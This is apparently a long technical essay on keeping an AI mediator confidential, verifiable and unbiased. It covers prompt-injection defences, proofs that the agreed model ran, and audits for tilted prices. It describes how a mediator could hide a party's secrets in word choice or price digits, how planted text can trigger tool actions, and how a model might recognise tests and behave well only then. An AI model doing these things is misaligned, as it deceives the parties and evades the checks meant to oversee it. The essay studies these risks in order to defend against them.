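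Giving a coarser answer is often better than adding noise. Issa and colleagues found in several examples that rounding gave better protection than independent noise. Suppose the mediator proposes the midpoint between the seller's and buyer's limits, rounded to the nearest 50. A seller with a limit of 400 who hears "500" learns only that the buyer's limit is between 550 and 650. If the price were an unrounded 500, she would know the buyer's limit was 600. But if the seller's limit is 460 and the buyer's is 480, no multiple of 50 lies between them, and they lose a sale they both wanted.

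### Persuasion

A mediator that can write freely may change what the parties want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well current models persuade people. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

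In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI models moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI's lead over professional canvassers was 5.9 points. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none of them did better than the AI's average.

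In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt they had been lied to had almost no connection with the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

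Unlike in a mediation, the models in these conversations had instructions to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody stood to lose more than £1. A buyer spending his own savings may be harder to persuade. But a mediator knows both sides' secrets and the parties expect it to be neutral, which may make it more persuasive. The AI's effect on opinions had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, though such fading would do little to help a buyer who raised his limit to 700 and signed the same afternoon.

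A word limit would help, but an AI that argues as well as a champion debater would still be too persuasive for a neutral mediator. Restricting it to fixed answers removes almost all of its ability to persuade. Where the parties need some free text, they can also control when the mediator sends it. If the buyer has to submit a binding price limit before the mediator writes anything, a story about a rising market can't change that limit, though it could still persuade him not to complain about the price.

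### Messages hidden in ordinary prose

Free text also gives the mediator room for a covert channel. A language model can hide one text in another of the same length (*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, 2025), so a proposal as long as the buyer's confidential notes could, in principle, contain all of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 published methods of hiding messages in natural language and 60 countermeasures. It describes a shift from rules of thumb to methods with security proofs, which suggests that the parties can't rely on a filter to find hidden messages.

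This research is mostly about people who use a model to hide a message. It does not show that a mediator would decide to hide one by itself. The recipient also needs to know the code. An honest seller wouldn't know it, but a seller who had helped train the model or planted an instruction in the evidence might. A seller's own AI might also recognise a code if it were a copy of the mediator.

The parties can narrow the channel without banning text. A program can build the ruling from sentences that both sides approved beforehand, so the model only chooses which ones apply. The program can also sort every list alphabetically, because five compromises can be arranged in 120 ways and their order could otherwise encode 6.9 bits. The parties can also re-run the model under settings that leave it no free choice of wording and check that the new text matches the original.

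A mediator can pass a message through the price alone. Suppose it may propose any price in the zone of agreement and picks 506, using the 6 to signal that the buyer's limit is in the 600s. The price looks fair to the buyer and is only 6 more than 500. But if the proposal isn't binding, a seller who knows the signal can reject it and hold out for 590. If ordinary software calculates the price instead, the model can't choose the digits.

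### When the mediator has to use tools

Some mediators have to take actions to do their job. An arbitrator may have to check a company register or release money from escrow, and an auditor may have to search a database. This is dangerous because the same model reads a party's documents and decides what to do next, so hidden text in a document can trigger an action.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading untrusted documents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or a name. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against the security policy.

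Suppose the house-sale mediator reads a surveyor's report, extracts the cost of repairs and looks up the local average. Invisible text in the report might change the cost from 40 to 90, but it cannot add a step that emails the bank, because the model that wrote the plan was never given the report. A policy can also keep any figure in the buyer's papers out of messages to the seller.

FIDES uses similar ideas, and Costa and colleagues measured how these affect an agent's performance. They used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent carries out 97 tasks in simulated applications while attackers plant instructions in the data. All results here are for GPT-4o. The task columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

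| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every real attack, but FIDES completed only about half as many banking and messaging tasks as the unprotected agent. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss for a system that also plans before it reads. Planning first reduced successful attacks to four in 949 attempts. Adding checks on where information came from stopped those four, but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance".

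Better models will probably recover some of the loss. OpenAI's o1, now an old reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68% because it handled the system's restrictions better. Other failures are by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The same rule will often block an arbitrator whose next step depends on the evidence.

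FIDES's partial solution is to let the untrusted document influence the plan by only one bit. The second model answers a yes/no question, such as whether the contract mentions strikes, and the planning model sees only that answer. A hostile document can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass a new instruction to the planning model. Counting bits therefore helps limit a decision's inputs as well as its outputs.

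These systems leave some gaps. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not cover leaks through timing, message length or the order in which the agent uses its tools. If the arbitrator searches a public register of bankruptcies halfway through the case, whoever runs the register may guess what the supplier's files contain. FIDES also depends on the planning model being trustworthy. The policy checks would limit a misaligned planner, but such a planner could still choose the worst plan they allow.

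In a mediation, the parties can read and sign the plan before it runs, and Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT could help them check it. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL plan into a model of every path the plan might take and tests it against rules about the order of events. The parties could require that no path releases the escrow money before a human has approved the ruling, and that every path ends with deleting the files. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the planning model uses to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

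### What the parties give up

A supplier that receives the single word "breach" doesn't know whether the arbitrator blamed it for the strike or misread a date. It can't easily appeal, and it doesn't know what to do differently next time. The firms could let the arbitrator pick one of 16 reasons they had drafted together, which would add 4 bits to the ruling. For cases that fit none of the 16, the firms could let a human appeal judge read the full reasoning, but they would then have to trust one more person with both sides' secrets.

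Follow-up questions are harder to replace, because a question to one side can reveal something about the other, as a proposal for the menu can. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) defines leakage for exchanges in which both sides make choices over several rounds. If the mediator picks each question from a list of 32, each choice can leak up to 5 bits, and ten rounds can leak up to 50. Asking both parties all 32 questions in every case prevents this leak, because the mediator no longer chooses what to ask. However, the questionnaire is tedious and leaves out questions that a good mediator would have thought of only after hearing the first answer.

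The greatest loss from restricting a mediator to a menu is probably its ability to propose new compromises. In the earlier sale, the menu allowed a deal that included the furniture, but only a mediator that could write freely would have suggested renting back the garage.

The two sides could take this risk in stages, starting with the menu and, if that produced no agreement, deciding whether to allow one proposal in free text. By then the buyer would be risking a secret about a sale that had already failed, although a leak could still cost him money if the two bargained again later.

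## Proving that the agreed model produced the output

The firms can't tell from a ruling of "breach" which model wrote it. The plan in the late-delivery dispute names one model, but the operator could run a smaller one to save money, run a retrained copy that favours suppliers, or add a line to the agreed model's instructions. Attestation exposes these changes only if the enclave's hardware is sound, so the firms may want a check that doesn't depend on the hardware.

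Some providers serve models that differ from the ones they advertise. *From Models to Services* cites a mid-2024 audit of nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of the 31 services tested differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Such differences can come from bugs rather than dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that kept Anthropic's own service from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks.

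The auditors compared many answers from each service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The firms could do the same with invented disputes, without the operator's help and without exposing any secrets. But the operator could run the agreed model throughout the tests and then replace it for the hearing. To detect a swap, the firms have to check the run that produced their own ruling, either by demanding a mathematical proof or by having someone repeat the run.

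### Proving an inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. It takes four steps:

1. The model's owner commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them, which goes into the signed plan. If the model is open, the firms can compute the hash from their own copy.
2. The designers of the proof system express the model as constraints, which are equations that hold only if each step of the calculation is right. Additions and multiplications become equations directly. For curved functions such as softmax, each input and its output must appear together in a fixed table.
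3. The operator runs the model, commits to the intermediate numbers and uses them to answer random challenges.
4. The firms check those answers against the commitments. They don't need the weights and don't repeat the calculation.

Random challenges work because a wrong calculation fails almost any random test. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a simple example, Freivalds' check. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. The checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares Yr with W(Xr), which takes far less work than multiplying W by X. If both calculate modulo a prime p, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/p. Full proof systems apply related tests to numbers that the checker never sees.

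Calculating modulo a prime could also let an operator cheat. Modulo 1,024, for example, 1,424 and 400 count as the same number, so an operator could swap one for the other and still satisfy an equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by limiting the size of the numbers in every equation so that none can wrap around. Its prime is about 2.1 billion.

Proofs have become much faster. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a time of 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch on Llama-3 8B. Sable proves a whole sequence at once instead of one token at a time. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion for each token.

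The zkLLM figures in the table come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). SLP, Lim and Yong's system, proves only part of the calculation. The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so their times are not directly comparable.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Prover time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
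|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | The next token after 1,024 tokens of text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| SLP | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the model's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds | 4.3 MiB | No |

A proof of one token could cover an arbitrator's whole answer if the firms label the three permitted rulings A, B and C. The length of the evidence is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve's 1,024 tokens are about 750 words, while the supplier may submit 250,000 tokens of emails. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but that is still a small part of the file. A proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which would hardly matter in a commercial dispute.

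According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid, so an operator could remove an exception from the end of a written ruling. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of full replies, with some tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model.

Sable, FlashProve and SLP all prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and this version can behave differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models lost less than two points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. As with encrypted inference, the signed plan should name the converted version, and the firms should test that version.

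*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still called the industry's proof systems early-stage infrastructure. That description seems fair for a mediator that reads hundreds of emails, but a mediator that reads two pages and returns one word could already use these systems.

### Running the model again

A simpler check is to give the same files to a second machine, run the agreed model there and compare the answers. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so both machines need the same seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random numbers. In a common method, the machine adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the second machine adds the same random numbers.

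The two machines may still disagree because computers round fractions at each step, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling, and different GPUs use different orders. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and produced 80 different texts.

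The checker feeds the model the files followed by the operator's whole answer, and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position. It reuses the operator's answer instead of generating a new one because one different word can change everything after it. It can check every position at once, which makes checking several times faster than generating the answer. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

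For the others, they measure how far the operator's token fell short:

gap = (highest total) − (total for the operator's token).

A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 5 almost certainly does not. The method sets the tolerance by running the agreed model honestly on several kinds of machine and measuring how large the gaps become. It then averages the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished the agreed model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

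A one-word ruling is far too short for this test, but the second run directly shows whether the agreed model would have given the same ruling, which is mainly what the firms need to know. If the checker's totals are 14 for "breach" and 9 for "no breach", rounding would not have changed the result. If they are 11.02 and 11.01, either ruling would pass, so a dishonest operator could choose the winner. The plan could require the arbitrator to return "cannot decide" whenever the totals are this close.

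The operator also must not choose the seed. If the model would rule "no breach" with one seed in ten, an operator that tries 22 seeds has a 90% chance of getting that ruling at least once, and the ruling will pass the check. The firms can prevent this by turning off the randomness, or by each contributing a random number to the seed after the evidence is fixed.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

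TOPLOC compares the model's internal values instead of its words. Once every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The checker recomputes the values and counts how many differ in scale from the recorded ones.

In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed. At least 67 differed when the model had a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when a different model ran. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 and added two limits on smaller differences. They found no false alarms or misses in their tests, but warn that slight retraining or a minor change to the instructions would be harder to detect.

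This fingerprint shows that the agreed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. An operator could write "no breach" itself, run the agreed model over the finished text and submit a valid fingerprint. The fixed-seed check is better for a mediator because it tests whether the model would have generated those words.

A party may also try to make an honest run fail the check. Ong and colleagues suggest that someone could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors. A supplier that expected to lose could hide such text in its emails, then demand that the firms discard the ruling because the two machines' results differed.

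Deterministic inference removes most of these difficulties. Some software adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the GPU is handling, so the same model on the same kind of machine always gives identical results. The checker can then treat any mismatch as a fault or fraud. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this will work across a market of providers with different equipment, but two firms preparing for one hearing can specify the equipment in the plan. Whole-number models such as Sable's should make this easier, since whole numbers have the same sum in any order.

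### Checking a sample of runs

An operator that handles many disputes may agree to random checks instead of a check on every run. Suppose it handles 1,000 runs and alters 1% of them, which is 10. A checker repeats a random 5%, or 50. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered run is

1 − C(990, 50) / C(1,000, 50) ≈ 40%.

The cheat therefore escapes more often than not. To raise the chance to 95%, the checker would have to repeat about 260 runs.

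These figures assume that the checker recognises every altered run it repeats. If it recognises only 80% of them, the chance of catching the cheat falls to about 34%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, an honest operator has a 39% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 50 checks, so the firms should investigate an alarm before they accuse anyone.

Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that runs on strangers' computers, paying the owners for valid work and penalising them for invalid work. The project checks their work with TOPLOC, and the owners don't know which runs it will check. In the example, a penalty of more than about 25 times the gain from one altered run would make altering ten runs unprofitable. But an operator that alters only the most valuable case has a 95% chance of avoiding a check, and the gain from that case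 may exceed any penalty it could pay. The parties to a large negotiation should therefore insist that their own run be checked.

Sampling can also reduce the work needed to prove a single run. Lim and Yong divide Llama-2-70B into 163 parts, and the operator commits to the numbers that pass between them. The operator then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. If the operator repeated the same fraud in 160 separately sampled runs, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to 95%, but a dispute that happens once is sampled only once.

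The operator must commit to its answers before anyone draws the sample. If it can work out the sample from its own commitments, it can fake part of the run and try again until the sample misses the fake. In Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, an operator whose fake was caught 95% of the time would need 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second. The firms or a public source should therefore make the random choice after the operator has committed to a single version.

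### How much room is left for hidden messages

Checking against a fixed seed also makes it harder to hide messages in the choice of words. If the operator changes "but" to "however" to pass on a digit of the buyer's limit, the checker will see that the model would have produced "but".

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measure how much information this could let an attacker leak. Their attacker has taken over an AI company's server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. At each position, they count the tokens that the checker would accept and use that count to calculate the maximum leakage in bits.

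For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. An attacker who could have stolen the weights in one day would need more than 200 days with the check. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while its main text gives 0.01%.

That protects a terabyte of weights well, but a mediation's secrets can be tiny. For a 500-token proposal, 0.5% of the 7,800-bit maximum is 39 bits, almost four times as many as it takes to encode the buyer's limit. The actual leak would probably be smaller, because the bound allows for the best possible attack. Deterministic inference would leak less, because it leaves only one acceptable token at each position.

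The bound applies to someone who tampers with the model's output, but Rinberg and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour. If the agreed model itself signals the buyer's limit by choosing between "but" and "however", the second machine will make the same choice and the check will pass. Only restricting the output limits this kind of leak.

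### Checking an answer without exposing the files

The customer can't repeat the arbitrator's run, because it would have to read the supplier's emails. A zero-knowledge proof can let the customer check the run without reading them. *NanoZK* (2026) treats both the input and the weights as private, so the checker receives only the answer and some commitments. In a mediation, each firm could publish a hash of its files before the hearing, and the proof could show that the ruling came from files matching both hashes.

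The operator still has to read the files to create the proof, unless it works inside an enclave. Some proofs also don't hide the input from the checker. Sable's, for example, requires the checker to know the prompt, and it reveals some information about the intermediate numbers. Neither firm could check such a proof, because the prompt would include the other firm's files, but a neutral auditor allowed to read both firms' files could.

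A second machine that repeats the run also has to read all the files, so they could leak from there too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checker in an enclave, or on a machine with almost no connection to the outside. Using an enclave means relying on the hardware again, though the firms can reduce that reliance by using a different make of processor for each machine. Checking only a random sample of runs exposes fewer files. In the example of 1,000 runs, 950 would never reach the second machine.

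The evidence used for a check can carry secrets. One TOPLOC fingerprint can hold 2,064 bits and an 18.8 MB proof can hold far more, while the arbitrator's choice among three rulings carries 1.6 bits. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing extra if the operator creates it honestly, but a dishonest operator that has read the files could hide a message in the proof's random numbers. The firms should therefore have an isolated program examine the evidence and report only "valid" or "invalid", which adds at most one bit.

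A single-use arbitrator also has to keep the files until the check is over. The firms could delete them earlier and resubmit them if a dispute arose, using hashes to show that the files hadn't changed, but the winning firm would have a reason to refuse. It is safer to finish the check before releasing the ruling, then delete the files from both machines.

### A valid proof of an unfair ruling

All of these checks compare the run with what the firms agreed to. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies particular weights, not the name a company sells them under. If the plan contains the hash of the wrong model, a valid proof will confirm that the wrong model ran. As with attestation, a model that has a backdoor or favours sellers will also pass. A perfect proof would show that the agreed model set the house price at 590, but not that the price was fair.

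## Checking for a biased result that passes the technical tests

The buyer and the seller would both accept any price from 400 to 600, so neither can see anything wrong with a price of 590. A mediator that favours one of them can therefore shift the price by up to 200 and still pass a proof of execution. It can also report "no deal", perhaps because it is biased towards another buyer, and the original buyer and the seller will each assume that the other wanted too much.

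### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Auctioneers have similar opportunities. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately. She can safely break the rules if everything a bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning he could have seen the same thing in an honest auction with different rivals. For example, the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. If he bids $100 and is charged $99, he can't tell whether anyone else really bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

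In another example, a middleman passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. He can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. If the seller asked for 400 and the buyer accepted 590, the middleman would make 190 on top of his commission. The parties to a mediation can prevent this by comparing the results they received and paying each other directly.

Akbarpour and Li call a set of rules credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following them as by cheating in ways no bidder could detect. They show that no revenue-maximising auction can have all three advantages in the table when only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution.

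| Auction | Each bidder makes one sealed bid | Bidders have no reason to lie | The auctioneer gains nothing by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The winner of a first-price auction pays his own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price. She can invent a rival bid in an ascending auction, but the real bidder may then drop out.

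These results assume that the auctioneer wants revenue. If she would rather sell to a friend, she can tell the highest bidder in a first-price auction that someone outbid him. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even when the seller cares only about money, the optimal first-price auction stops being credible if she has private information about her own costs. Nobody can list all the aims a misaligned model might have, so the parties need rules that let them detect cheating whatever the motive, not just rules that make it unprofitable for a mediator that wants money.

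### Using commitments to catch a false result

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gets around this trilemma with commitments, which hide a bid but prevent the bidder from changing it later. Each bidder sends a commitment to the auctioneer, who forwards it to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids, which she also forwards, so everyone can work out who won and at what price.

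The auctioneer can still cheat by inventing bidders. Suppose the real bids in a second-price auction are 5 and 10, so the winner should pay 5. The auctioneer could commit to fake bids of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, then reveal only those up to 9 and claim that the bidder who bid 11 had disappeared. The winner would then pay 9. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, anyone who commits to a bid without revealing it therefore pays a fine to the winner. They prove that a large enough fine deters the auctioneer if the bidders' values follow certain distributions, including the uniform one. For some distributions in which very high values are more common, no fine is enough.

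The house sale has only two parties, who know each other, so the mediator can't invent a third. The buyer and seller can exchange commitments to their limits before the mediator sees either number. Each commitment must include a long random string, because otherwise the other side could try all 1,024 possible limits until one matched. After the mediator announces a result, the buyer and seller reveal their limits and check the result.

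The parties give up their privacy to make this check. In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, every bidder sees all the revealed bids. In the house sale, this loss of privacy would do the most harm after a "no deal" result, because the buyer and seller might still bargain and would now know each other's limits. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing that the result follows from the committed limits without revealing them. For a simple price, the parties can also run the comparison themselves with a garbled circuit, which makes a false "no deal" impossible.

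None of these checks excludes a price of 590 if the agreed rule allows any price both sides would accept. The parties also need a rule that leaves the mediator only one correct price.

### Fixed pricing rules

The obvious rule is to split the difference, which gives 500. If the mediator announced 550 instead, the price would still look honest to each side, because the seller would infer that the buyer's limit was 700 and the buyer would infer that the seller's was 500. They would discover the lie if they both revealed their limits. This check is easy to do after a deal only because the midpoint keeps so little secret. If the mediator was honest, each side could already work out the other's limit from the price, so revealing the limits would disclose nothing new.

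It also encourages lying. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a version of this rule in which both sides submit sealed offers. Suppose the seller's limit s and the buyer's limit b are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, they submit

seller's offer = ⅔s + ¼

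buyer's offer = ⅔b + 1/12.

The buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's only when b − s is at least ¼, so a deal needs a gap of a quarter of the range. In the house sale, that is about 256, but the real gap is only 200. The seller would claim a limit of about 522 and the buyer one of about 485. An honest mediator would correctly report "no deal", although both would have accepted 500.

A price that doesn't depend on what the parties claim gives them no reason to lie. Suppose they draw a price at random from 0 to 1,023 before submitting anything, and the sale goes ahead only if the price is within both parties' limits. If the seller claims a limit of 450 instead of her real limit of 400, she can't raise the price, but she can lose the sale if the draw falls between 400 and 449. If the sale goes ahead, she learns only that the buyer's limit is at least the price.

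However, only 201 of the 1,024 prices fall within both parties' limits, so this sale would close about 20% of the time. Five draws would raise the chance to 66% if both parties accepted every price within their limits. But the buyer would then have a reason to refuse 590 and hope for a lower price, so the first draw has to be final. The parties should also make the draw themselves instead of leaving it to the mediator. They can each commit to a secret number, reveal both numbers and add them modulo 1,024. If one of them refuses to reveal, that has to count as "no deal", or a party who disliked the price could blame a computer crash and ask for another draw.

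The parties could instead agree on one price in advance, perhaps from a public valuation. If it were 512, the house would sell, and the seller would gain 112 and the buyer 88. The figures in the last two columns are averages for sales in which every limit is equally likely. A deal counts as possible whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's.

| Rule | The house sale | Possible deals that close | Possible gains achieved |
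|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with both sides using the equilibrium above | Fails | 56% | 84% |
| Price fixed at 512 | Closes at 512 | 50% | 75% |
| Price drawn at random | Closes about 20% of the time | 33% | 50% |

The midpoint does best on average because most of the deals it loses would have gained the parties little. But the estimate depends on both sides calculating their offers perfectly. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considers traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead. If nobody can observe how many, the only rules that give traders no reason to lie are random posted prices, which don't depend on what the traders claim. That is a good argument for a posted price when the parties are inexperienced, or when nobody knows how their AI delegates bargain. However, a fixed price gives influence to whoever produces the valuation, so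 the parties should settle it before either knows whether a high or low figure would help.

### Losses that nobody caused

A better pricing rule can't rescue every deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit. The limits are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Their theorem proves that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

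- The sale happens whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever their limit.
- Nobody outside the sale contributes money.

The house sale shows why money is the obstacle. The seller has no reason to exaggerate if the amount she receives doesn't depend on her own claim. The rule could pay her the buyer's limit of 600 and charge the buyer the seller's limit of 400. Both would be honest and every possible deal would close, but someone would have to supply the missing 200. With limits spread evenly over the range, the average shortfall is a sixth of the range, or about 170 per negotiation, including those that end without a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The subsidy equals the whole average gain from trade, so nobody would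 want to pay it.

The theorem has exceptions when only a few limits are possible. If the seller's limit is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every possible deal. The house sale has 1,024 possible limits, which is much closer to the continuous ranges the theorem assumes.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that, for evenly spread limits, no rule achieves more on average than the equilibrium in which a deal requires a gap of at least a quarter of the range. Even then, 44% of possible deals fail with an honest mediator. A buyer who later learns that the seller would have taken 400 shouldn't conclude that the mediator cheated, because the correct answer depends on the limits they submitted. "No deal" was correct if the seller submitted 522 and the buyer 485, but false if the seller submitted 400 and the buyer 600.

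### Looking for a tilt across many sales

When the mediator has discretion over the price, one result proves little, but a pattern may emerge over many sales. An auditor can measure where each price falls between the two limits:

position = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

A price of 500 in the house sale has a position of 0.5, and 590 has a position of 0.95. Suppose an honest mediator's prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between the limits. The average position should then be 0.5, with a standard deviation σ of 1/√12, or about 0.289. To detect an average tilt of δ, the auditor needs about

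n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

sales. The 1.96 gives an honest mediator a 5% chance of failing the test, and the 0.84 gives a tilted one an 80% chance of being caught.

| Average tilt | Shift in a sale like this one | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | About 65 |
| 5% | 10 | About 260 |
| 2% | 4 | About 1,600 |
| 1% | 2 | About 6,500 |

A clean result from fewer sales is weak evidence of fairness. With 400 sales, the test would miss a 2% tilt about 72% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had a similar problem when testing whether human forecasters had absorbed the biases of language models. It found no significant effect, but Spiro calculated that 179 questions gave only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

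The test is also poor at finding rare cheating. If a mediator is fair in 99 sales out of 100 and sets a position of 0.95 in the other, the average moves by only 0.0045, which takes about 32,000 sales to detect. A mediator that cheated only in one very valuable sale would pass. The average also wouldn't reveal a mediator that always favoured the larger firm, if that firm was the buyer half the time. The auditor would have to test for that separately, and each additional test can raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an honest mediator has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold would raise the number of sales needed to detect a 2% tilt from about 1,600 to about 3,100 per test.

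Reducing the mediator's discretion makes the test much stronger. If an honest mediator's prices stayed close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 50 sales would be enough to detect a 2% tilt. The parties can also test the mediator on invented sales, swapping the two sides' names and keeping everything else the same. This takes little effort and doesn't expose anyone's secrets, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until a real sale.

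### Auditing without keeping everyone's secrets

Calculating the position of a price requires both limits, which a single-use mediator deletes. Keeping a file of every sale would make the test possible, but it would create the collection of secrets that deletion is meant to prevent. Even the position alone is sensitive, because a seller who knows that her limit was 400, the price was 590 and the position was 0.95 can work out that the buyer's limit was 600.

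The test needs only a total, so the auditors can use the same method as the siblings who added up their savings. Before an instance shuts down, an ordinary program inside its enclave calculates the position in thousandths, such as 950, and gives each of three audit firms one share of it. After 1,600 sales, the firms can work out the total, but they can't learn the position for any one sale unless all three collude.

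An unbiased mediator's total should be about 800,000, and within 23,000 of that 95% of the time. A 2% bias towards sellers would add 32,000 on average. The firms should announce totals only for complete, separate batches, because overlapping totals could expose a single sale, as the two average salaries exposed the tenth employee's pay. Later instances of the mediator must have no access to the shares, so that the audit doesn't give the model a memory.

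This method works for prices but not for a ruling of "breach", which has no position to measure. Checking that ruling requires reviewing the evidence again. The enclave could encrypt the files and the model's reasoning and keep them for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The key could be divided between the two firms and an auditor, with any two of them able to open the record, so that the winner could not block a review by refusing consent. To prevent the auditor from helping one firm read the other's files, the key should work only inside an enclave that runs an agreed audit program and returns either "follows the instructions" or "needs human review".

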